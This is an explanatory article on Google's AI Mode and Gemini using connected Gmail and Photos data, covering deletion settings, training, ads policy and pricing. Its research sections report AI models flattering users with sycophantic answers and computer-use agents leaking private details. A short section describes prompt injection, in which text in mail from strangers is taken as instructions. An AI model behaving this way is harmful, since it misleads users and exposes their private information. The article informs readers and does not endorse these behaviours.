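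A shorter email could reveal more. For example, the traveler's sister might have made the booking and written, "Booked us into Alder House, 3–6 March. Ground floor, so your knee should cope. Ana". Those fifteen words leave little to condense, so the "summary" may be the whole message, including the remark about the knee. Ana wrote only to the traveler and had no say in the settings on the traveler's account.

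### Disconnecting the apps and deleting the history

To disconnect an app, the user returns to "Connected Content Apps", presses "Connected" next to Google Workspace or Google Photos, and confirms. AI Mode then stops using that app for new answers. *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?* (Shah, 2026) reports that a notice at this point warns that Google can still use data it has already collected, including for ads.

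The saved data needs a second step:

1. Open My Google Activity and select Search Services History.
2. To stop saving activity and clear the past, choose "Turn off" and then "Turn off and delete activity".
3. To keep the history on, delete individual items instead, using the filter to find a particular service.

Choosing "Turn off" alone leaves the existing history in place, and Google can go on using it. Users can also set the history to delete itself after a chosen period, which limits how much builds up while the apps are connected. A phone or computer may keep its own record of searches, and deleting the account's history won't necessarily clear it.

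Someone who values years of saved travel and map activity may not want to delete everything. They can instead delete one or all of their AI Mode conversations from its history panel, as Google's *“AI Mode” in Search Labs* explains. This should remove most of what came from Gmail or Photos. Checking My Google Activity afterward is still worthwhile, because the permission also covered the other Search services.

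The table applies these steps to the Alder House booking.

| Action | New AI Mode answers can draw on the email | Booking details in Search Services History | Copy already taken for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the email from Gmail | No | Remain | May remain for up to four years |
| Disconnect Workspace | No | Remain | May remain for up to four years |
| Delete the history only | Yes | Gone | May remain for up to four years |
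| Disconnect and delete the history | No | Gone | May remain for up to four years |

Disconnecting alone might not stop the booking from influencing later answers. Chen notes that AI Mode also draws on Search Services History. If an old answer there mentions Alder House, AI Mode could bring it up again when the user asks about the same city.

The last column doesn't change because Google has already separated the training copy from the account. Tom's Guide calls this copy "anonymized", but Google says only that it disconnects the data from the account and filters it, which doesn't guarantee that nobody could recognize the person. If Google no longer knows whose booking it is, it presumably can't find the copy when the traveler asks to delete everything. The only reliable way to keep an email out of training is to act before AI Mode has used it.

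Sood offers another option, turning off Personalized Recommendations. This goes further than disconnecting Gmail because it ends personalization across Search services, including personalization based on past searches. But it doesn't delete the history, and Google can still show saved places and use a saved home address to interpret a search for something "near home".

Turning off Search Services History has more effect on training, because Google then stops using new activity to train its generative AI models unless the person sends feedback. AI Mode still answers questions and may temporarily use recent searches to understand them, but the person loses features that depend on the saved history, such as returning to an old conversation.

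### How the Gemini app and Google Photos differ

Disconnecting Gmail from Search does not disconnect it from the Gemini app, as Shah and HelenTech both point out. A person who wants to disconnect it from both must use two menus. In the Gemini app, the controls are under "Personal Intelligence" and then "Connected Apps".

When Personal Intelligence arrived in the Gemini app, Google reset existing connections to Workspace and Photos, so users had to connect them again. With the new Search settings, Google kept users' earlier choices. A reset is more trouble for users, but it gives them a reason to reconsider a permission whose meaning has changed.

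In the Gemini app, a user can also turn off Personal Intelligence for one chat from the Tools menu before an answer appears. This gives more protection than the "Try without personalization" option, which regenerates an answer after the app may already have read the email. Google still saves the chat and may use it to personalize later ones, and the next new chat starts with Personal Intelligence on. A temporary chat is not saved to the account's activity.

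Google explains deletion more clearly for the Gemini app than for Search. To stop Gemini from using a fact, the user must disconnect the app that contains it and delete every chat that mentions it. If the user does only one of these, Gemini may still find the fact in the other place. The same reasoning applies to AI Mode and Search Services History. Google also warns that after someone deletes an email or photo, Gemini's answers may not reflect the change for days. It gives no time frame for Search.

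Google Photos has stricter rules than either product, as long as the pictures stay there. In its *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub*, Google promises not to use personal data in Photos to train generative AI models outside Photos. Human reviewers don't see the answers from Ask Photos unless the user sends feedback or Google is dealing with abuse. They may see the questions after Google has disconnected them from the user's account, but the user can opt out of this review.

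Once someone connects Photos to Search, those promises alone no longer determine how Google can use the data. Search's policies apply to the data it receives, and Google may train on summaries and inferences based on the library, though still not directly on the pictures. Photos' inferences can be quite personal and may include the ages of the people who appear most often, where they were, and details of the user's life.

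The same question can therefore fall under different rules depending on where the user asks it. A parent who wants to know which beach the family visited in 2023 can ask in Google Photos, where the stricter terms apply. AI Mode is worth using only if the answer also needs the web, for example to check whether the beach café is still open.

### Choosing what to connect

Many people can get most of the benefit of connecting an app by typing the relevant details into their question. "Restaurants near Alder House, 3 to 6 March, no stairs" takes a few seconds to write and gives AI Mode nearly everything useful in the booking email. Google may still save that question and train on it, but the question contains only what the user chose to type. Connecting an app is more helpful when the person doesn't know a detail, such as the exact model on an old receipt, or doesn't know that it matters.

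A person can also upload a single document or picture without connecting anything. This limits what AI Mode sees, and the person can crop out a name or an account number first. However, uploading a picture can protect it less than connecting the whole photo library would. Google doesn't train directly on the pictures in a connected library, but an upload can become saved media in Search Services History, and Google uses saved media to develop the AI models behind features such as AI Mode and Lens, as 9to5Google reports.

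Users who don't want Google to save their media can uncheck "Save media" in the Search Services History settings before uploading. Google promises to ask permission before sharing anyone's media with outside reviewers to improve its models.

People whose personal mail contains other people's confidential information have the strongest reason not to connect any apps. A therapist who arranges appointments from a private Gmail account can't predict which messages AI Mode will use. The risk is much smaller for someone whose mailbox is mostly receipts and newsletters, and connecting Workspace alone is a reasonable way for them to try the feature. Gmail supplies more usable facts than Photos, and leaving Photos disconnected keeps pictures of friends and children out of Search.

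| Choice | What speaks for it | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Connect nothing | Mail and photos stay out of Search, and the user can type the few details that most questions need | Google still saves and may train on typed questions if the history is on |
| Connect one app | Workspace alone covers bookings and receipts, where the feature is most useful | The permission covers the whole mailbox and may extend to more Workspace apps |
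| Connect everything | It suits people who often ask questions that combine mail, photos and plans, and who have little confidential material | More data can reach training and human reviewers, and there is more to delete later |
| Upload single items by hand | The user decides exactly what AI Mode sees | Turn off "Save media" first, or Google may keep the file and train on it |

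## Checking a personalized answer for mistakes and unwelcome inferences

A personalized answer can be wrong and still look convincing, because it contains real names, places and dates from the user's mail. Venkatachary's January 2026 paper on the design describes eight kinds of error that Google was working to fix. The list concerns the Gemini app, but AI Mode probably runs on the same engine, so its users can expect the same errors.

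### The errors Google lists

| Error | Google's example | How a user might notice |
|---|---|---|
| "Tunnel vision" on one interest | A coffee lover asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary full of coffee shops | One interest keeps appearing where the question didn't call for it |
| A relative's tastes taken for the user's | Someone buys heavy metal tickets for a brother's birthday and gets suggestions for nearby concerts | The answer mentions a preference the user doesn't have |
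| Missing records | A summary of last month's activities covers only a fraction of them | The user remembers something the answer leaves out |
| Confused dates | The model treats a graduate school deadline as past when it is still to come | The date in the cited email doesn't match the answer |
| Misread family ties | The model takes a mother for a grandmother, or a sibling for a friend | A label is wrong, or a suggestion suits someone of a different age |
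| Unnoticed divorce or death | The model suggests an anniversary dinner with a former partner | This is usually obvious, and may be painful |
| A purchase assumed kept | The model recommends the next book in a series, though the user returned the first one | The answer treats a receipt as proof that the user still has the item |
| Corrections forgotten | The user says they don't usually eat steak, and a steakhouse appears again a week later | An old mistake comes back in a new conversation |

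Google uses "tunnel vision" to mean relying too heavily on a personal inference where it isn't appropriate, which researchers call over-personalization. The coffee itinerary is easy to spot, but Venkatachary also gives the example of someone with an upcoming marathon who asks what socks to buy and gets only running socks. That list looks fine unless they remember they wanted socks for the office.

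Several of the errors come from reading too much into a record. A ticket receipt shows who paid, but that person may not be the one who likes the band. MediaPost's *Google Will Know You Better Than You Know Yourself* recounts an example from Woodward in which the user's son is the golfer, but hundreds of photos from a golf course might suggest that the user loves golf. A confirmation email shows that someone booked a table, but a later email may show that they cancelled it. If AI Mode finds only the first email, its answer will be wrong even though it cites a genuine source.

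People can easily catch mistakes about their own tastes, but errors about things they have forgotten are more dangerous, since forgetting is often the reason they asked. For example, someone who is wrongly told that an application deadline has passed may give up on the program without opening the email.

### How small error rates add up

Trip planning combines many personal details, and each one is another possible source of error. Google's *How Gemini plans such detailed vacation itineraries for you* describes Gemini cross-referencing times and locations before it fits activities into the user's schedule.

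Suppose an itinerary rests on five facts: the hotel's address, the arrival time, the number of travelers, a food allergy and a dinner on the second evening. Suppose each is 95% likely to be right, and one mistake doesn't make another more likely. The chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so nearly one itinerary in four would contain at least one wrong fact. With ten facts, the chance falls to 60%. For a 95% chance that all five are right, each would have to be about 99% likely to be right.

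The 95% is an assumption, because Google doesn't publish error rates. The errors are probably not independent either. If AI Mode picks last year's booking, the address and the arrival time may both be wrong. If each fact is still 95% reliable, the chance that all five are right is between 75%, if no two errors ever occur together, and 95%, if they always do. When errors cluster, fewer itineraries contain mistakes, but those that do contain more of them on average.

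Checking even some of the facts helps. If the traveler confirms the hotel and the arrival time, the chance that the three unchecked facts are all correct is 86%. The booking is a sensible place to start because so much else depends on it.

### A checking routine

1. **Open the cited email or photo.** Check the date, the name on it and whether it concerns the right trip. Then search the mailbox for later messages from the same sender. The citation won't reveal a cancellation that AI Mode missed.
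2. **Run the question again without personalization.** If the sock recommendations suddenly include ordinary socks, the marathon was probably narrowing the list. For a question that needs the booking, type in the relevant details by hand.
3. **Correct the answer in specific words.** Venkatachary gives "remember that I don't eat meat" as an example of a correction, and notes that the model more often misses corrections when a prompt is ambiguous. "Don't suggest steakhouses" leaves less room for error than "I don't usually eat steak".
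4. **Ask again.** Check that everything that depended on the mistake has changed. A new hotel address, for example, should bring new restaurants. If the correction matters, test it again in a new conversation a few days later.

For a deadline, a medical appointment or a nonrefundable payment, it is safer to use AI Mode to find the original email and then rely on the email, though this would be excessive for choosing a lunch spot.

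### Why irrelevant details get into answers

Researchers have tested over-personalization mainly in chatbots with memory, meaning stored facts about the user that software adds to the model's input. None of the studies below tested AI Mode, which searches a mailbox and bases its answers on web pages. But they examine how a model uses personal details once it has them, which is also a problem for AI Mode.

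*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,700 test questions based on long conversation histories from 20 people. Some questions are unrelated to the person's interests, and others only seem related. The researchers tested six models without memory and with four different memory systems. Adding memory lowered the scores by 26% to 61%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, scored 99.6 out of 100 on completely unrelated questions without memory, 69.0 with a simple retrieval system and 25.7 with a more elaborate one. A score near 100 is expected without memory because the model has no personal details to misuse, so the gap between the two memory systems is more informative. Hu and colleagues found that sophisticated systems, which summarize memories or build a picture of the user, generally caused more over-personalization than simple retrieval.

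The paper also looked for the cause and found that the memory systems kept retrieving entries even when nothing relevant existed. The models then gave the retrieved text more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. (Attention measures how strongly a model draws on each part of its input.) Filtering by similarity can't fully solve this, because the memories retrieved for the misleading questions really were close in meaning to those questions. For example, if someone who loves cooking asks about the history of salt, their favorite recipes are related to the question but don't help answer it.

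A second benchmark, *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 newer models on harder cases, each consisting of 4 to 16 memories followed by a question. Of the 500 cases, 200 tested whether a memory from one part of a user's life would wrongly affect an answer about another. The median model failed 53% of these. Gemini 3 Pro failed 59.5% and Gemini 3 Flash 79.5%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 failed 4%.

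These figures overstate how often an ordinary answer goes wrong. The researchers searched for cases that made models fail, and counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers was bad. A 53% failure rate could therefore mean that as few as 18% of individual answers were bad, even on these difficult questions. AI Mode used Gemini 3 when Personal Intelligence launched there in January 2026, but newer models have since replaced it. The range still shows that a model can have access to personal details and mostly avoid using them.

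This restraint also led GPT-5.2 to miss helpful memories. It failed to use one in 23% of the cases that called for it, compared with 4% for both Gemini models. Pulipaka and colleagues found the same trade-off when they filtered memories by similarity before giving them to the model. The strictest filter cut irrelevant use of memories from 50% to zero, but failures to use helpful ones rose from 20% to 97%. Having a second model choose the memories worked better. It reduced irrelevant use to 31%, while failures to use helpful memories rose from 19% to 27%.

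Grouping memories under headings such as "Health" and "Schedule" may be a gentler remedy. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same benchmark in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*. Their best version reduced the use of irrelevant memories by an average of 8.8 percentage points, and the models missed slightly fewer helpful ones. That is a worthwhile gain for a change in layout, though the models still used irrelevant memories in close to half of these deliberately difficult cases.

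### When personal context makes a model too agreeable

Personal details can also make a model sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy. In another 200 cases, Pulipaka and colleagues stored a user's belief or trait and then asked a question that called for an objective answer. The median failure rate was about 98%, and Gemini 3 Pro failed every case. Financial questions had the highest average failure rate and health questions the lowest, at 89%. Hannoon and colleagues reported that grouping the memories by topic barely helped.

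The same caution about difficult cases and repeated attempts applies here. In a more realistic study, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile and asked five models for advice on ten personal disputes.

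The disputes came from Reddit forum posts where readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such answers 30% of the time with no personal context. Adding a memory profile was associated with an increase of 45 percentage points, compared with 12 points for the full conversations. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either.

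The short profile had a larger effect than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize that came with it may have mattered more than the profile's contents. If so, product designers could reduce the problem without giving up personal data, for instance by telling the model not to personalize its view of who was right.

The students also rated how well two of the models guessed their political views. GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses were somewhat accurate for 71% of students and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45%. When a model guessed well, its policy explanations moved toward the student's views by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

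A mailbox could reveal similar things through donation receipts, newsletters and arguments with relatives. Anyone who asks AI Mode whether an investment was sensible or an angry email was fair should therefore turn personalization off for that question. Describing the situation as if it had happened to someone else may also help, because earlier research that Jain and colleagues cite found that models agree more with beliefs stated in the first person than in the third.

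### Private facts in the wrong setting

A fact that is harmless in one setting can be damaging in another. A patient expects a doctor to know about a diagnosis but doesn't expect a landlord to learn of it. The theory of contextual integrity treats privacy as a matter of such expectations. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) explains that these expectations depend on the type of information, who sends and receives it, whom it concerns, and the terms on which it is shared. Sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting where the person first disclosed it.

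One test based on this theory, the CIMemories benchmark, gives a model an invented person's profile and a task such as applying for a bank loan. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) explains that each fact is labeled as appropriate or inappropriate to share for each task. Medical history, for example, doesn't belong in a loan application. Each additional task gives the model another chance to reveal something it shouldn't. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that after 48 tasks, a small model had inappropriately revealed about 26% of the facts at least once, while a new training method kept that figure below 5%.

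Models are much better at withholding personal facts that are obviously irrelevant than ones that seem connected to the task. *PiSAs* (2026) tested AI systems that serve several users and found that they passed on unrelated personal facts only 1.6% of the time. The rate was 53.0% for facts that seemed relevant to a decision but should have played no part in it, and 35.9% for private details attached to information that the task did need. For example, an assistant asked to tell the landlord when a plumber can visit needs to know that the person is out from two until four, but the calendar entry may read "oncologist, 2–4".

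Agents that operate a computer for their user also do badly at keeping information private. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested 15 of them on everyday requests in a simulated workspace with six apps, and 12 revealed private information in more than half of the scenarios. The scenarios were deliberately hard, so these rates are better for comparing agents than for estimating everyday risk. Safeguards that required no retraining cut leaks by 33 to 36 percentage points and also made the agents more useful.

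Usually, only the person whose data AI Mode uses sees the private details in its answer. Other people may see them when that person shares an answer, searches with a colleague watching, or has AI Mode write something for others to read. An entry that AI Mode adds to a shared calendar is worth checking before anyone else opens it.

### What mail and photos can reveal

A mailbox contains evidence about most parts of a person's life, even if they never describe it in an email. Nikhil Lai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says in Fast Company Middle East's *Google promised not to show ads based on your emails* that email reveals travel plans, purchases, subscriptions, life events and professional interests, and often predicts behavior better than browsing does. Photos add faces, places and dates.

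The invented examples below show how a model might draw sensitive conclusions from ordinary material, and how each could be wrong.

| Evidence | Possible inference | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy receipts and clinic reminders | The user has a chronic illness | The user collects medicine for a parent |
| An old payslip and a letter refusing a loan | The user has a low income | The user has since found a better job |
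| Photos with a partner that stop in May | The couple has separated | The partner took the later photos |
| Pictures of a child's fourth birthday party | The user has a four-year-old | The child is a niece |

A wrong inference can embarrass someone or lead to poor advice. A correct one can also be unwelcome, particularly if the person never told anyone. The last two examples also involve people who hadn't connected any apps themselves. Labeling family relationships in Google Photos tells Google more about such people. Google says the "Remember List" in Photos lets users view and delete facts they have asked it to save, but the list doesn't include everything Photos has inferred.

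According to Venkatachary, Google's model "aims to avoid making proactive assumptions" about sensitive subjects such as a person's health, but will discuss them when asked. This is sensible, because someone looking for a restaurant shouldn't have to read about their blood pressure. But "aims" is not a guarantee. Health is also the only example given, so it isn't clear whether income or marital problems count as sensitive.

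The rule is also about assumptions, and the model doesn't have to assume anything when an email contains an explicit diagnosis. The model might leave out restaurants with stairs because of a knee operation without mentioning the knee. Because it will discuss health on request, anyone who picks up an unlocked phone could ask for a summary of the owner's medical appointments that would once have taken an hour of searching to put together.

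Users can ask AI Mode what it can tell about their health or finances from their mail. The answer may be a useful warning, but it isn't a complete list, since missing records are among Google's known errors. It also gathers the sensitive facts in one saved response, which Google may use for training. Searching Gmail directly for words such as "diagnosis" or "salary" gives a fair idea of what is there without creating that summary.

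### David Pierce's test of Spark

In June 2026, David Pierce of The Verge tested Gemini Spark, an AI agent that can carry out tasks for its user. Spark is a different product from AI Mode, but Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* says it draws on connected apps and Personal Intelligence. His test therefore gives some idea of what a Google model can find in an ordinary family's data.

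Pierce asked Spark to plan a July weekend in Hershey, Pennsylvania, with his wife, two children and dog. AIChief's *Gemini Spark*, which retells his article, reports that the itinerary ran to several thousand words and began with directions from his home address. It used the dog's name, which Pierce thought must have come from emails with the vet. Spark worked out that one son was young enough to enter the amusement park free and that the other, aged three, needed a ticket. The itinerary also reflected that Pierce's wife avoids onions and scallions, that the couple had concert tickets for Saturday night, and that the tickets included parking.

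Pierce had included none of this in his request. He found the plan impressive and expected to follow it almost exactly. But he was disturbed that Spark treated the data "not as something to be protected, but as something to be mined", as Fast Company Middle East quotes him.

One good itinerary is weak evidence of reliability. It relied on at least eight personal facts, counting the wife's name, and even if each had only a 95% chance of being right, all eight would be right about two times in three. Spark did miss that Pierce's parents were coming along to look after the children, and suggested hiring a babysitter for the concert. When Pierce mentioned his parents were coming, Spark referred to them by name and switched its recommendation from a hotel to an Airbnb. It already had access to their names but apparently not to the plan, which the family may never have written down.

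Spark could also act on what it found. When Pierce asked, it found his wife's email address, wrote her a message that sounded more suitable for a business colleague, and sent it with the itinerary attached. The stiff tone was harmless, but sending an email to the wrong person might not be. With AI Mode, the user can generally read an answer before anyone else does.

### Messages from strangers

Anyone who knows a person's email address can put text in their mailbox, and many calendars accept invitations from outside senders. An assistant that reads this material may treat false information in it as reliable. It may also mistake words in a message for instructions from its user, a problem that security researchers call prompt injection. Language models receive both instructions and information as text and don't always distinguish between them.

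Even ordinary messages can affect AI Mode's answers. The experiment by Sussman and colleagues got fictional products into its recommendations without hidden instructions. A false phone number for a bank or a changed payment address could do much more harm than a recommendation for a fictional running shoe.

Google has "done work to increase resistance to prompt injections", Venkatachary writes, and has improved its protection against misuse through cyberattacks. The paper gives no test results, and some injections could still succeed. They could do more harm through an agent that can send messages or use websites. Willison (2026), a software developer, expected people to pass very sensitive data through Spark and hoped that Google had made its protections "bullet-proof".

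Users can't inspect those protections. If a personalized answer includes instructions to call a number, log in, pay or share a document, they should check who sent the email behind the answer and then contact the company through its official website or app.

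## How connected data can shape ads and prices

People who connect Gmail or Google Photos to Search may see ads that reflect what those apps contain. Google's privacy policy has allowed this since 16 October 2026, although Google promised in 2017 to stop using Gmail content for ads. The change doesn't affect people who haven't connected the apps.

### The 2017 promise

When Google launched Gmail in 2004, it scanned messages to choose the ads beside them, so an email about a ski trip might bring up an ad for ski rental. The practice drew lawsuits and steady criticism from privacy advocates, as TechSpot's *Google's privacy policy now has a loophole* recounts. In June 2017, Google promised that the content of consumer inboxes "will not be used or scanned for any ads personalization", according to MindLounge's *When AI reads your email* (2026). At its developer conference in May 2021, Google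 repeated the promise for Gmail, Photos and Drive.

Gmail still carried ads after 2017, but Google chose them using other data, such as searches and YouTube activity. Searching for ski boots could lead to an ad for them in Gmail, but emailing a friend about skiing would not. Google's promise covered where it got the data for choosing ads, not where the ads appeared. Personal Intelligence makes the source of that data harder to track because it brings information from email into Search, where Google already used people's activity to personalize ads.

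### What Google told users before October 2026

Google announced tests of ads in AI Mode in May 2025. That November, some users saw ads at the bottom of its answers, according to 9to5Google's *Google AI Mode is still testing showing ads in search results* (2025). According to TechSpot, Google said in March 2026 that AI Mode would stay free of ads for people with Personal Intelligence for the time being, but that it expected ads to work similarly for them later.

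A few months later, the journalist Jared Newman asked Google whether it used Gmail data for targeted ads, and a spokesperson, Allie Bodack, said it didn't. When Newman asked about places outside AI Mode, such as regular Google searches, Bodack answered "that's not the case today", Fast Company Middle East reports. Newman pointed out that neither reply ruled out a change.

By 24 June, Google's help page about Gemini features in Photos already allowed for such a change. Google promises there never to use personal data in Photos for ads, except when people open that data to other services that support ads, for example by turning on Personal Intelligence in Search and connecting Google Photos.

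The main privacy policy had no such exception until October. For almost four months, a person who read it would have concluded that their photos couldn't influence ads, even though the Photos page indicated that they could. Bodack's answer doesn't contradict the Photos page, since it described what Google was doing and the page covers what Google may do. The April version of the page users were most likely to check before connecting an app explained AI training and human review at length but didn't mention ads.

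### The privacy policy of 16 October

Google's old policy ruled out personalized ads "based on your content from Drive, Gmail, or Photos". Google kept that wording and added an exception for users who choose to make the data available to other Google services that support personalized ads. Sood reported the change a week after it took effect.

*The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026), by the Taiwan-based community anoni.net, compares the policy's old and new texts and finds two related edits. Google added a sentence saying that Search may process some of the data users let it access in order to personalize content, including ads. Google also added "personalized content from Google services" to its general description of what personalized ads are based on, which previously listed "interests and activity".

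By 1 November, Google said on its help page for connecting apps that ads won't be based directly on the inbox or photo library. It then explained that Search may refer to summaries, excerpts and inferences from both, and added, "That same info may be used to show you ads."

As in Google's statements about training, the word "directly" rules out using the inbox itself, but not using information Search has taken from it. For many purposes, this makes little difference. A one-line summary of the Alder House booking, for example, would be about as useful for choosing an ad as the full confirmation email.

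TechSpot believes this is the first time since 2017 that Google's policy has allowed any use of inbox content for ads. It also reports that Google has started testing ads in AI Mode for people who use Personal Intelligence, so the exemption from March no longer applies to everyone.

The exception covers Drive, although users couldn't yet connect Drive to Search when the policy took effect. Anyone who connects it later will do so under terms that already allow for ads. Google Wallet appears in neither the exception nor the old promise about Drive, Gmail and Photos, though Google may protect Wallet data under other terms.

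### From a booking email to an ad

Suppose the Alder House traveler asks AI Mode for restaurants near the hotel and a day later sees an ad for airport transfers in the same city. The booking email could have led to that ad through the following steps.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Search reads the booking email to write its answer | Google confirms this and uses a hotel booking as its own example |
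| Google saves the question and answer in Search Services History | Google confirms this |
| Google uses the history to personalize ads | Google confirms this in general, depending on the user's settings |
| Summaries and inferences from email help to choose ads | Google confirms that it may do this, but not how often it does |
| The booking led to this particular ad | Only inference |

Newman had worked out the first three steps by mid-2026 from Google's support documents. He was concerned that an answer based on an email could be added to the record Google uses to target ads, though he didn't think Google was scanning whole inboxes to build advertising profiles. Google's later help text confirmed that his concern was reasonable.

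On Newman's reading, an email can influence an ad only after AI Mode has used it in an answer, so a person who rarely asks personal questions exposes little. The October policy may go further, because it refers to data that users "allow Search to access", which could include emails that AI Mode has never used. Google hasn't said whether it interprets the phrase that broadly.

The last step is hard to prove for any single ad. The traveler may have looked up the city in Maps or visited the hotel's website, and many websites use Google's tracking code. The ad might also have appeared for anyone who asked about restaurants in that city. Someone who sees an ad that matches a private email has reason to check their settings, but the match alone doesn't show that Google used the email.

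An ad could also reflect the email without drawing on any saved history. If AI Mode's answer mentions a late arrival and Google picks an ad to suit that answer, the flight confirmation has influenced the ad. It isn't clear whether Google would consider this a personalized ad or just one that fits the current search.

### Where AI Mode shows ads

Ads in AI Mode became much more common during 2026. In late May, paid listings marked "Sponsored" were appearing among the ordinary recommendations in the middle of answers, according to MediaPost's *Google 'Sponsored' Ads Emerge In AI Mode* (2026). *Google AI Mode Shows Ads On 1 In 3 Commercial Keywords* (Southern, 2026) reports that by July an analysis had found text ads on nearly a third of commercial keywords. AI Mode rarely cited the advertisers as sources. An answer's sources are therefore unlikely to support a sponsored hotel that appears in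 it, so the label is worth looking for.

At the end of October, Google extended these ads to ten more countries, including India, Australia, Canada and Nigeria. It planned to add Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom before the end of the year (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*).

Google also introduced ads on follow-up questions in the United States, as Sood (2026) describes in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*. In *Google AI Mode Multiturn Ads*, Schwartz (2026) reports finding them live in early November. People tend to reveal more in follow-up questions than in their first one. A person might begin with "hotels in Chicago" and, three questions later, have mentioned a budget, a bad knee and a child who needs a separate bed. These details can help Google choose an ad even if the person hasn't connected any apps.

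Personal Intelligence and ads in AI Mode don't always reach a country at the same time. MindLounge cites a Google page that excludes the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria from Personal Intelligence. That page may describe the Gemini app more than Search, but MindLounge also checked a paid account in Poland and found no option to connect Gmail or Photos as of 25 October. People in these places may see ads in AI Mode, but the new exception won't apply to them until they can connect an app.

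### Google's defence and its critics

Google's main defence is that people choose to take part. In March, it told users that they decide whether to connect apps and can disconnect them at any time. Google also says it won't base ads directly on anyone's inbox or photo library, or give advertisers access to either. Sood notes that Google doesn't give advertisers a person's name or email address without permission. Personalized ads may not draw on sensitive categories such as race, religion, sexual orientation or health. According to Shah, data that the Gemini app takes from Gmail or Photos isn't used for ads, so people can still ask questions about their mail in that app.

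Some of these limits are important. A hotel chain can't buy a list of people whose inboxes contain a booking with a rival. The new exception applies only to people who have connected an app, whereas before 2017 Google scanned the mail of people who had asked for nothing in return.

Lena Cohen, a staff technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that ordinary users couldn't tell how their email might be linked to ads. "It's unacceptable that it takes a journalist asking the company," Cohen told Newman. She said this before October, and Google has since answered part of the complaint by putting the exception in writing. But a person who connected Gmail in March did so while the privacy policy still ruled out ads based on Gmail, and may never read the new version.

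Other critics object to the change of purpose. Sood argues that people who are happy for Google to use a booking to answer a question might not want it to use that booking to choose ads. Shah doubts that most people would have agreed to the ad clause if Google had asked them. Shah has no real evidence for this, but Google could easily find out by offering a separate switch for ads next to the "Connect" button. The menus that reporters describe have no such switch.

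The exclusion of sensitive topics is weaker than it sounds. MindLounge points out that it limits how Google may use a sensitive inference but doesn't stop a model from making one. Ordinary information can also reveal sensitive information. In a 2013 study of about 58,000 volunteers, Cambridge researchers used only Facebook likes to tell Democrats from Republicans, and were right 85% of the time. Likes are different from email, and the volunteers weren't typical of the population. Still, the Alder House traveler's request for a ground-floor room looks like a travel preference, but the reason is a knee operation. An ad system could use that preference without recording anything under "health". Google hasn't said how it treats such cases.

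Google also has a strong financial reason to use this data, since its parent company, Alphabet, earned 73% of its revenue from ads in 2025. Newman called mining personal data for advertising the logical next step. This incentive doesn't make Google's assurances false, but its statements in March and mid-2026 described its policy at the time, which changed within months. It would be sensible to read the current assurances as descriptions of present policy too.

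### Does disconnecting the apps end their use for ads?

Press reports seem to disagree about how people can opt out. Sattelberg (2026) wrote in *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data* that disabling Personal Intelligence doesn't opt people out. Shah and TechSpot both present disconnecting the apps as a way to opt out.

Distinguishing old data from new resolves much of the disagreement. Disconnecting stops new details from coming in, but Google can still use the answers already saved in Search Services History for ads until the person deletes them. Sattelberg's claim is right about those saved answers but too broad overall.

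TechSpot mentions that users can also turn off ad personalization in My Ad Center, Google's page of ad settings. This affects the ads but doesn't necessarily stop AI Mode from using data from the connected apps.

| Action | New details from mail and photos can shape ads | Saved answers can shape ads |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the apps | No | Yes |
| Delete the history only | Yes | No |
| Disconnect and delete the history | No | No |
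| Turn off ad personalization only | Probably not | Probably not |

Google hasn't said which inferences it stores for advertising, or for how long. If it had already placed the traveler in a group such as "frequent visitors to Chicago", deleting the old answers might not remove that label immediately. Taking both steps also wouldn't remove ads from AI Mode, because Google can still choose ads based on the words of the search.

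Turning off ad personalization is the best compromise for most people who like the feature but not the ads. They keep the personal answers, and the ads should become less specific. Someone who objects to Google holding the data at all is better off disconnecting the apps and deleting the history.

### From personalized ads to personalized prices

Information that helps choose an ad could also help a seller set a price. Surveillance pricing means charging people different prices based on their personal data. A mailbox is unusually useful for this because emails can show what a seller would most like to know, which is how badly someone needs a product and how much they have paid before. For example, a flight confirmation shows when a traveler needs a hotel room, and old receipts show what the traveler usually spends.

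A seller can also keep prices the same for everyone but change which products each person sees, which is often called steering. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission gave the example of a store that might show more expensive baby thermometers first to a shopper whose data suggests they have a new baby. That shopper is then likely to pay more. Steering would fit easily into AI Mode, which already selects a few products to recommend out of hundreds.

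### A hypothetical airport transfer

In this invented example, a company offers rides from an airport to the city, and each ride costs it $25 to provide. One evening, 100 travelers want a ride. Sixty of them land early enough to take a train, so they would pay at most $45. The other forty land after the last train and would pay up to $70.

| Pricing | Travelers who buy | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|
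| $45 for everyone | 100 | 100 × $20 = $2,000 |
| $70 for everyone | 40 | 40 × $45 = $1,800 |
| $45 or $70, depending on the traveler | 100 | (60 × $20) + (40 × $45) = $3,000 |

If the company must charge everyone the same, $45 is the better of the two prices. If it knows who lands late, it can earn another $1,000 by charging each of the forty late travelers $25 more for the same ride.

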